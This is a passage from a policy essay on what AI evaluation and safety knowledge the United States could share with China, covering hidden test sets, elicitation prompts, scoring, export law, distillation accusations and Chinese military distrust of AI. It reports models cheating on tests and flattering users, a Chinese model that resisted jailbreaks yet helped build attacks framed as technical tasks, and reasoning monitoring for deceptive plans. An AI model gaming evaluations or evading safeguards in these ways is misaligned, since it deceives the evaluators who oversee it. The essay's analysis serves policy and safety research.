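The tasks themselves can help a rival more directly. To train a model by trial and error, a developer needs problems and an automatic way to check whether the model has solved them, and a good hacking test supplies both. A few dozen tasks are probably too few to teach a broad skill, but software that generates thousands of them would be valuable. Even a developer who never trains on the tasks can use the scores to track its progress. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this can also do good, because developers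 who chase a high score on a safety test may end up with safer models.

CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 provides some evidence that developers tailor their models to known tests. The model matched American models released about two months earlier according to DeepSeek's own figures, but according to CAISI's it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On a public test of repairing software faults, V4 scored 74 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a test CAISI had kept private that involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

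This doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained towards the public test. The two tests measure different skills, and V4 also did badly on hacking puzzles that CAISI had not kept private. DeepSeek may have reported the tests on which its model looked best. Still, a test loses much of its value once developers have seen it, so evaluators have a reason to keep tasks secret from everyone, including friendly domestic companies.

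Tasks about weapons are also a problem because a well-chosen question can show which step in making a weapon is difficult, and the answer key may show how to get past it. CAISI keeps its sensitive biology questions private. It also scores only whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, not whether the answer is correct. The scores show how freely a model answers questions about dangerous biology but not whether its answers would help anyone, since a model that gave convincing but false answers would look as dangerous as one that gave correct ones.

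### "Think step by step"

The clearest case of a testing technique that became a capability technique is the phrase "Let's think step by step". In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave arithmetic word problems to a version of InstructGPT, with and without that phrase at the start of the model's answer. The phrase raised accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on one set of problems and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on a harder set of school mathematics problems.

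The phrase improved the model's answers without any retraining. A language model produces its answer a piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. With the phrase in place, the model wrote out intermediate results and could build on them, instead of going straight to the answer. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have badly underestimated what the model could do. But anyone using the model for a real task could add the same phrase and get the same improvement.

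Developers later made the phrase largely unnecessary. According to Bucknall and colleagues, some added it to the instructions that a model receives before every conversation. From 2024, OpenAI with its o1 model and then DeepSeek with R1 also used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. The models learned to write long chains of reasoning, and often to check and correct them, without being told to. A rival who had learned of the phrase early and in secret could therefore have gained both by using it and by taking it as a hint about what to train for. But Kojima and colleagues published it, so American and Chinese developers could use it at the same time.

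Prompts still matter, though usually less. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it used a prompt that Z.ai had recommended for mathematics, which asks for an explanation, a final answer and a level of confidence. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Here the knowledge went from China to the United States, and Z.ai had already put it online.

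Testers also raise scores by giving a model tools and letting it work for longer. CAISI uses a standard agent program that lets the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and it publishes the limits it sets. In one hacking test, for example, a model may use a million "weighted tokens", with the text it writes counted in full, each new piece of input at 23 per cent and total input at 2 per cent. A rival would learn little from these details. It would learn much more from an unpublished technique that doubled a model's hacking score, and most of all from one that did so through extra training, because elicitation of that kind is hardly different from building a more capable model.

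Joint tests of American models could also give a Chinese partner access to models with weakened safeguards, which could be worth more than any testing method. Refusals get in the way of measuring what a model can do, so developers often give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A Chinese partner working on the same terms could use a powerful model that would help with an attack, and could save its answers for distillation.

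### Scores, thresholds and results

The mathematics of scoring is safe to discuss because it comes from school examinations. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of solving it is 1/(1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)). The evaluators choose the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit the results, then convert ability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800. Opus 4.6 would therefore have about a 75 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time.

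Sharing marking schemes requires more care than sharing formulas. CAISI judges how much a model helps with a forbidden request by counting the relevant keywords in its answer, using a separate list for each question. The list for a question about a pathogen might come close to giving the answer.

Scoring methods that check how an agent reached its result seem well worth sharing. A test that checks only the result will miss an agent that reached it the wrong way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, gives the example of an agent that books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake along the way. He told the Associated Press that testers have to look at every step. Methods for finding such mistakes, or for catching a model that cheats on a test, would help Chinese evaluators notice dangerous behaviour. They would also help developers a little, because a model that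 cheats during training learns the wrong behaviour.

Thresholds contain even less engineering detail, and Chinese organisations have begun to publish their own. A framework by Z.ai and Concordia AI sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a green model in full. A yellow model calls for a staged release, access for approved researchers only, or hosting on the company's own servers while evaluation continues. Developers hold back a red model until it has been reviewed. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin, 2026) suggests the framework as a possible template. Comparing such rules gives away nothing about how to build a model. Sharing an exact pass mark on a known test is riskier, since a developer could train a model to score just under it.

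Test results reveal the most about the country that produces them. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included scores for Mythos Preview, a version of the model that Anthropic reportedly refused to let a Chinese think tank use. Readers in Beijing could see that Mythos, with its outer safeguards switched off, got more than two and a half times as far as GLM-5.2 in a test of exploiting software flaws. The US government chose to publish those scores, but by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that outsiders had not seen. Unpublished results from those evaluations would show a rival what upcoming models could do.

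Publishing the weaknesses of a Chinese model also carries a risk. Z.ai can use the findings to improve its next release, but criminals can use them to choose a model that will help them. Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that have already been downloaded, but warning the developer privately would at least delay criminals from learning about the weaknesses.

### What the Americans and British already publish

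Much of the software and guidance for testing models is free. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives away Inspect, the software CAISI uses for many of its own tests. Developers publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list vulnerabilities that AISI found. NIST has issued guidance on the statistics of evaluation and on monitoring models after release.

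The centre has also published several evaluations of Chinese models. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In December the centre evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's models.

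The GLM-5.2 assessment of July 2026 shows how much of the design is public. CAISI downloaded the model's parameters and ran them on rented servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores to check that it had set the model up properly. It then ran nine capability tests and compared the results with those of American models. The table gives the results of five of the tests, as percentages.

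| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known software flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Repairing software faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

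CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a leading American model from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as one from February. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

In tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten technical tasks that amounted to building an attack, without saying anything malicious, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. An engineer at Z.ai could learn from the report what to fix and how CAISI had measured it, but not the private questions.

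This flow of information has since slowed or stopped. Transformer dates a ban on publishing assessments to June 2026, but the centre released two in July, so either the ban came later or it had exceptions. In August, Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped, and by November the centre was no longer publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If that continues, Chinese evaluators will find it harder to learn current American methods without an exchange. They would then have more to learn from talks, and more information could leak.

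### Testing together while revealing less

The simplest precaution is to keep the tasks hidden and exchange only scores. NIST has a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own servers, so its developer never sees the questions. CAISI did this with Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

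Chinese evaluators can't do the same with the leading American models, most of which are closed. They would have to send their test questions to an American company's servers, and the company could record them. So keeping tasks hidden currently protects American testers better than Chinese ones, and Beijing might ask for something in return.

Secure computing could reduce this imbalance. One side would put its model into a protected environment, the other would put in its test, and only an agreed result would come out. CAISI (2026) announced in March that it would work on such methods with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data without handing it over. The announcement describes a research agreement and gives no trial results. Bucknall and colleagues mention early proofs of concept that kept test data private, but these fall short of showing that two rival governments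 would trust the same machine with a secret model.

Even a perfect system of this kind would protect only its inputs. It would still disclose the model's score, unless the parties agreed to reveal only whether the model passed. Even then, repeating the test with different pass marks could reveal the score. A test of 40 tasks has 41 possible scores, and six pass-or-fail results with well-chosen pass marks are enough to identify the model's score.

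Alternatively, both sides could test a model that neither needs to hide. The American and British institutes did this with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The network had no active defenders, so the result is better evidence about poorly protected companies than about well-guarded ones.

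The same exercise shows why evaluators might want to compare results. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on the test of exploiting software flaws, although CAISI had reported 21.4 per cent for the same model and test earlier that month. Different set-ups may explain the gap. If Chinese and American testers each ran an agreed test on an open model, they could find out how much their results depend on the set-up. They would also find out who was better at elicitation. If the Chinese team got 40 per cent from a model and the Americans got 30, the Americans would know that they had missed something, even if nobody told them what.

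A less ambitious plan is to write new tests together and publish them. Concordia AI (2024) and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation brought together more than 20 specialists from several countries in December 2024, and in their summary they described jointly developed open test suites as a particularly promising opportunity. They also mentioned shared testing environments and coordinated red-team exercises, but warned that formal standards may be premature. Open tests would reveal only what the participants had agreed to publish. However, developers could train on them, so they are better suited to subjects where a higher score would be welcome, such as resistance to hijacking, than to hacking or biology.

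### What could be exchanged at little cost

American officials could discuss general threat categories, statistics, the layout of reports and the rules that follow from a result without giving Chinese developers much help. With slightly more caution, they could also discuss methods for detecting cheating. They could tell Chinese companies about flaws in those companies' models. They should not share unpublished hacking tasks with automatic scoring, weapons questions and their marking schemes, new elicitation techniques, or detailed results for unreleased American models. Bucknall and colleagues rank evaluation among the harder areas for cooperation, and that ranking therefore fits the middle stages of evaluation better than the first and the last two.

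The items that give little away could still be useful. Lee and Hedlin write that some Chinese government bodies lack technical capacity, and that much of the country's expertise sits in private research institutes with no power to demand access to a company's best models. Advice on how to organise pre-release testing might help those bodies more than any single clever task. But it is difficult to find someone to give it to, because China has no central counterpart to CAISSI and several ministries and agencies share the oversight of AI.

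The American side is not much better equipped. CAISSI has no permanent head. The Associated Press puts its annual budget at $10 million, while Lee and Hedlin put it at $15 million and the British institute's at almost $90 million. In October the administration was planning to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. CAISSI's small staff will need clear instructions before meeting anyone from Beijing, because they will have to separate harmless procedure from sensitive technique during the conversation.

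## How much is already public, and what direct exchange adds

How much CAISSI's staff could give away depends on what their Chinese counterparts can already read. Most evidence on this comes from counts of published papers, which show that Chinese researchers participate fully in public safety research. But these counts can't measure how much the leading companies keep private.

### Who writes the papers

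The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University, counts English-language articles on AI safety. According to ETO's *AI safety*, authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 of these articles between 2019 and 2024, and authors at Chinese organisations to 6,772. Over that period, output grew by 66 per cent in the United States and 365 per cent in China.

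Other researchers also use the Chinese work. About 14 per cent of each country's articles were among the most cited, and Tsinghua University had more articles in that group than any other organisation (145, compared with 126 for Carnegie Mellon). A joint paper counts for both countries, and citations are only a rough sign of quality, but these figures suggest that Americans can learn from Chinese research too.

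ETO defines safety very broadly, including security and related concerns, and selects articles with a machine-learning model that sometimes makes mistakes. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that the count also omits unpublished research and articles published only in Chinese. Omitting the Chinese-only articles understates China's output, but omitting unpublished research matters more here because only unpublished knowledge can leak.

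American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in the decade before 2025, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers and has stayed ahead since. But American researchers wrote most of their safety papers without a foreign co-author.

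*China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (*Scientific Reports*, 2024) offers some evidence that both sides gain from working together. Part of the effect may come from selection, since well-known scientists attract foreign partners more easily.

Cooperation has since become harder. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US–Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, announced that it would not review papers from institutions under American sanctions. The organisers reversed the decision four days later and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. The China Association for Science and Technology still refuses to count papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2026 when it assesses scientists'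 work. Some Chinese researchers told the magazine that they or their colleagues might stay away from the conference.

If joint work keeps declining, each side will rely more on reading the other's papers. A new official exchange would then restore contact that scientists once had without government help.

### What companies publish and what they keep

American developers publish a good deal of safety research. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for problems such as flattery and willingness to help with misuse, and both published their findings. Two months later Anthropic released Petri, free software that automates part of this testing. One model plays the user and tries to lead the tested model into deception or other bad behaviour, and another model scores the conversation. A Chinese evaluator can download and modify Petri without contacting Anthropic.

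The same companies withhold most of what they know about training their best models, including the data, the code and the settings that worked. They also hide some of what the models write. When OpenAI released its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Safety researchers want the full text because it may reveal that a model is planning to deceive someone, but rivals also want it to train their own models.

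That conflict has since worsened. OpenAI said it blocked an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning and traced some of the activity to people connected with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). An exchange on monitoring a model's reasoning could therefore use examples from an open-weight model, but not from a closed American one.

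Chinese developers tend to reveal more about their best models than American developers do, though they rarely publish the training data. DeepSeek's report on R1 even described two approaches that had failed. One rewarded the model for each good step of reasoning instead of only for the final answer, and the other had it search through many possible continuations. From the published report, American developers learned which ideas had not worked for a competitor.

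Nobody has measured what share of safety knowledge is public, but it clearly differs by subject. Testing software, general alignment methods and most interpretability research are easy to find, while the practical details of commercial training are not. The claim that safety research is "already public" is therefore roughly right for university research but much weaker for work inside leading companies.

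### Chinese safety research

China's published safety research goes well beyond the alignment methods its companies use. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. The laboratory also published tests of Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, self-copying and deception. It concluded that some models had reached the level at which developers should take extra care, but that none had crossed a red line. The same month, it released a version of an Alibaba Qwen model that it had trained to be safer, and reported no loss of general ability.

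Concordia AI's survey that year found that Chinese groups were publishing more than twice as many papers on the safety of advanced models as a year earlier. The survey covers a narrower subject than ETO's figures, so it is better evidence that Chinese interest extends to the dangers discussed in US–China talks.

Seventeen Chinese companies have signed voluntary safety commitments issued by a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had also signed the international commitments that developers made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Chinese developers have promised to test their models, but they report so little about the results that it's unclear how well they do it.

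Because of this work, American officials at a meeting would not need to explain what a dangerous-capability evaluation is or why anyone would run one. They would sometimes learn as much from their Chinese counterparts as they taught them.

### What people learn only from each other

Besides tacit knowledge, a meeting can pass on failed attempts, unpublished results and an experienced person's judgement about which method to try. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a team knows of ten ways to stop a reward model from being fooled, only one of them works, and each takes two weeks to test. Testing them one at a time in random order takes 5.5 tests, or 11 weeks, on average. If a colleague names the right one, the team needs only two weeks. If the colleague can only say that three of them fail, finding the right one among the other seven takes eight weeks on average.

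A team with plenty of chips could test all ten at once, so the advice would save it money but hardly any time. Chinese developers who can't buy enough advanced chips would benefit more. American chip controls therefore make knowing what not to try more valuable to China.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied how this kind of knowledge spreads by following British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser whose design had been published. None succeeded from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had built one, and advice from middlemen who hadn't built one was not enough.

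Collins later described a Cold War case. Around 1980, physicists in Moscow measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after someone strikes it. Western laboratories failed to match the result for about 20 years, and some doubted it. A group in Glasgow succeeded after one of the Russians worked alongside them and showed them, among other things, how to grease the thread that held the crystal.

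Published work can still spread well without such contact. The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied how the First World War and the subsequent boycott of German and Austrian scientists cut researchers off from foreign journals and conferences. Scientists who had relied on the best foreign research then produced much less important work, because reading that research had been so useful to them.

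AI research probably depends less on personal contact than laser research does. A program runs the same way in Beijing as in California, without adjustment by hand, and anyone who downloads code and a trained model has a working example to study. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI announced o1, although OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1. Keeping the method secret therefore gave OpenAI only a short lead. R1 isn't a clear example of a team working something out alone, though, because American agencies say that DeepSeek had help from the outputs of American models.

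Practical skill matters more in very large training runs, because most teams can't afford to learn by repeating them. The laser study suggests that people who have managed such runs could leak this skill but diplomats could not. It also suggests that length of contact matters. In two days of talks, an engineer could name the method that worked but could hardly teach anyone how to run it, while a six-month research visit could allow time for both.

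### What American law allows

Under American export rules, a company can "export" technology just by explaining it. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) quotes the rules as counting "oral exchanges of information in the United States or abroad" as exports, and the current rules treat conversation in much the same way.

US export controls exempt published work other than encryption software. Anyone may discuss a published paper with anyone else without a licence, according to the *Deemed Exports FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls.

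The exemption also covers some unpublished work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes the results of fundamental research from the controls if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. A Berkeley professor can therefore tell a colleague at Tsinghua about a paper she plans to publish next month. The exemption ends if her university or a sponsor decides to keep the result proprietary, and it does not cover an OpenAI engineer who explains a trade secret.

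A conversation that loses the exemption may still be legal. Whether someone needs a licence depends on the technology, its destination, its use and the recipient. Much ordinary knowledge about AI appears on no specific control list, so an American can often share it with a Chinese institution if no military use is involved. But the Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Sharing anything the export rules cover with a listed organisation may require a licence, even if others could receive it without one.

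Two of the Chinese institutions most active in safety discussions are on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. The department added Zhipu and nine related companies in January 2025, saying in the Federal Register (2025) that they advanced China's military modernisation through AI research. In March it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped to host the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing a year earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses the academy of acquiring American items to support military modernisation and of developing AI models and chips for defence purposes. Both listings require a licence for everything the export rules cover, and officials refuse it by default.

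The academy asked the department to remove it from the Entity List, calling AI a shared resource for humanity, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025). The notices give the government's reasons in a sentence or two but include none of the evidence, so outsiders can't judge how strong the military links are.

An American can send Zhipu a published paper on testing models for deception and discuss it. If she works for a company and adds an unpublished technique that raises the test score, she probably needs a licence that she won't get. Sharing the same technique with an unlisted developer might be legal, although it would leak just as much. Zhipu's listing therefore blocks some harmless technical help to Zhipu while still allowing some harmful help to other developers. The bill by Liccardo and Kiley, which would remove legal barriers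 to safety talks, may be aimed partly at this problem.

Many people are more cautious than the law requires. An American computer science professor told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells staff that the exemption for fundamental research does not cover collaborations with listed parties. That is stricter than the federal text, under which the exemption depends on whether researchers are free to publish, with no mention of their partners. But the university has some reason for caution, because joint projects can easily involve equipment or private software that the exemption doesn't cover.

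The controls keep expanding. In November 2026 the department listed a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, citing concern about the diversion of advanced chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. Alibaba called the decision mistaken and said the subsidiary had never diverted any. The company is also contesting the Pentagon's claim that it supports the Chinese military, and in October a federal judge blocked some of the resulting restrictions, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*.

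### Distillation

Chinese developers have other ways to acquire American capabilities, and distillation is the one American companies complain about most. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic accused at least seven Chinese developers and gave much larger numbers. The table shows four of them, from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

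| Developer | Exchanges with Claude alleged by Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | more than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | more than 3.4 million | June and July |

These add up to nearly 190 million. Anthropic also said that Alibaba had used Claude to help build its training systems and research model design. If so, Alibaba obtained engineering advice as well as training data, and an unpublished tip from a safety meeting would add less to what it could already learn from a very capable assistant at any time of day.

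The American government broadly supports the accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) calls distillation the core of the six accused companies' development strategy. It says Moonshot copied skills in reinforcement learning, software engineering and mathematics, and used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

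Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but all three came out after R1's release in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. They also name one of OpenAI's open-weight models as a source for Moonshot, although anyone could download that model legally. These problems don't disprove the main charge, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly what each company took.

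The Chinese companies and Beijing dispute the accusation of distillation. VOA reports that Moonshot credited Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture and denied that they came from distillation. In the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model on web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. China's government, which had already called the accusation groundless, threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used the accusation to contain Chinese development, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The same article mentions a report that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to generate early training data.

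The number of exchanges is also weak evidence of how much the Chinese models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and only Anthropic can check its records in full.

Anthropic also says that models built through distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, because a developer who wants a rival's coding skill has no need to copy its refusals. Chinese models may therefore gain the capabilities of American models faster than they gain comparable safeguards. Supporters of sharing can fairly point out that a ban on safety exchanges would not correct this imbalance.

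### Open models, hiring and theft

Open-weight releases transfer more knowledge out of China than into it, because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Chinese developers can still study American open models in detail, but so can everyone else, and the American companies have chosen what to release.

Hiring transfers practical skill better than any other route. In 1998 Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing that Bucknall and colleagues describe as the most prominent American venture of this kind in AI software. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese developer 01.AI. Developers outside China benefited too. In 2015 a team at the laboratory invented deep residual networks, a way of training models with many more layers, which was adopted worldwide.

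The flow of people has mostly favoured the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, find that American strength in AI has lasted and depends on Chinese talent. Those researchers could take a great deal of practical knowledge home if they left, so a policy that made them feel unwelcome might cause more of it to leak than years of official talks would. An American professor told The Wire China that his university now gets hardly any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

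Thieves can get material that no company would share. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. He had copied files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not safety methods. One case proves little about what other spies want, but anyone able to copy internal files would probably start with the designs, code and trained models that save the most money.

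### The gap, and what an exchange could change

The most useful recent estimates of China's lag come from CAISI's tests, which put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind and GLM-5.2 six. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

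These figures put the gap at about half a year but are too rough to show whether it is closing. They mostly compare released models, and American companies may have stronger unreleased ones. They also measure general ability, and nobody has a similar estimate for safety knowledge, where RAND thinks the American lead is clearer.

Computing power probably affects the gap much more than a safety exchange could. VOA cited a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said that losing all access to overseas data centres could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Christiano and his critic guessed that the launch of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by between 1 and 16 weeks. Explaining one unpublished refinement to a laboratory that already uses RLHF should have a far smaller effect. A gain of two weeks, which seems generous, would close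 about 8 per cent of a six-month gap.

That share could grow if American companies stop distillation. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model for specific tasks. RLHF is part of that stage. Without distillation, Chinese developers would need another source of post-training knowledge, and an engineer's unpublished advice would be more useful to them. As the United States closes other routes, it will have to choose more carefully which engineers it sends to the talks.

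## Whether shared safety methods would help China's military and censors

Safety researchers who share their methods with China could help its army without making any model more capable. Suppose a drone's software identifies ships correctly 95 times out of 100 in tests, but nobody can predict when it will make a mistake. A commander might refuse to let it choose targets, because it could mistake a ferry for a warship. A safety researcher might then show the designers how to make the software recognise unfamiliar conditions and hand the decision back to a person. The software would be no better at identifying ships, but the commander might now use it.

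Reliability research could therefore increase military use of AI, even when it does not raise a model's test scores. But this would happen only if distrust of AI limits the Chinese military's use of it, and if the research Americans might share would reduce that distrust.

### What Chinese military writers say holds them back

The most detailed evidence of distrust comes from *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or its academies wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

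Many of the authors distrust current AI. They complain that nobody can explain how neural networks reach their answers, that the systems may behave unpredictably or escape control, and that an enemy can fool them with misleading inputs. Bresnick lists 20 examples of such concerns, eight of them about explainability. He concludes that unreliable systems will lose their operators' trust, "making soldiers less likely to use them effectively (or at all)".

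But he doesn't say how many of the 59 papers express distrust, so his study can't show whether distrust is the main obstacle. His search terms may also have made it look more common than it is. He searched for articles that combined AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "nuclear weapons", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", and people who write about nuclear stability tend to worry about machines that misbehave.

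The papers also describe many problems that alignment research could not solve. China has little combat data because it has not fought a war for over four decades, and some of the data it has is still on paper. The authors complain of poor sensors, weak cyber security, and data links that are slow or easy to jam. Testing is an exception, because the two governments may exchange methods for it. The authors consider testing essential for trust in intelligent weapons and say that China lacks good standards for it.

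*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. The main worries in these articles were a shortage of data, officers who don't understand AI, and new weaknesses such as hidden backdoors, invented facts, and errors so unlike human ones that operators overlook them. The RAND team found little about uncontrolled AI or escalation, which many of the writers Bresnick studied had discussed. This may be because the report drew heavily on engineering journals, or because the army now keeps such discussions secret. Military theorists had raised both dangers in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, in 2023.

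The political scientist Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the same newspaper for articles insisting that a human commander makes the final decision. He found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025, while the number of articles mentioning AI grew more slowly, from 967 to 2,513. The increase might reflect distrust of machines, but officers also have a professional interest in saying that machines can't replace them. The newspaper prints only what the leadership authorises, so the counts reflect the official position rather than officers' private views.

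In June 2026 PLA Daily called flattery by AI models a "severe threat", Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. The PLA Daily article warned that a model might endorse a commander's mistakes or distort its assessments to support a choice he had already made. It blamed training methods and human feedback. Safety researchers know this problem well. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a reward model can learn to favour agreement. A method that reduced flattery without making a model less helpful would therefore meet a need that the Chinese military has publicly described.

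The PLA is experimenting with AI despite its distrust of the technology. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, they found the PLA testing AI for uncrewed vehicles, cyber defence, target acquisition and advice to commanders. Many of the requests set short deadlines that allow for fairly cheap trials. The researchers also think that China's leaders want AI advice partly because they don't trust their own chain of command, so distrust of people may push the army to use AI despite its doubts about the technology.

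A request for proposals shows only what the army wants to try, which may differ from what it would rely on in a war. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up battlefield decisions or coordinate groups of machines. More recent demonstrations go further. In January 2026, a PLA institution tested a swarm in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones, according to Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026).

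Other obstacles would remain even if Chinese engineers learned to build reliable models. China still depends on foreign chips for its most advanced AI, and its army may lack skilled staff, as Bresnick points out in *China Bets Big on Military AI*. Lim adds that Xi's purges of senior officers give the survivors a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. An AI system that advises commanders would learn from these false reports, and no safety method could make the reports accurate. Systems that work mainly from sensor data have less of this problem, so the reliability argument is stronger for a drone that identifies ships than for a program that advises a general.

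### Military use so far

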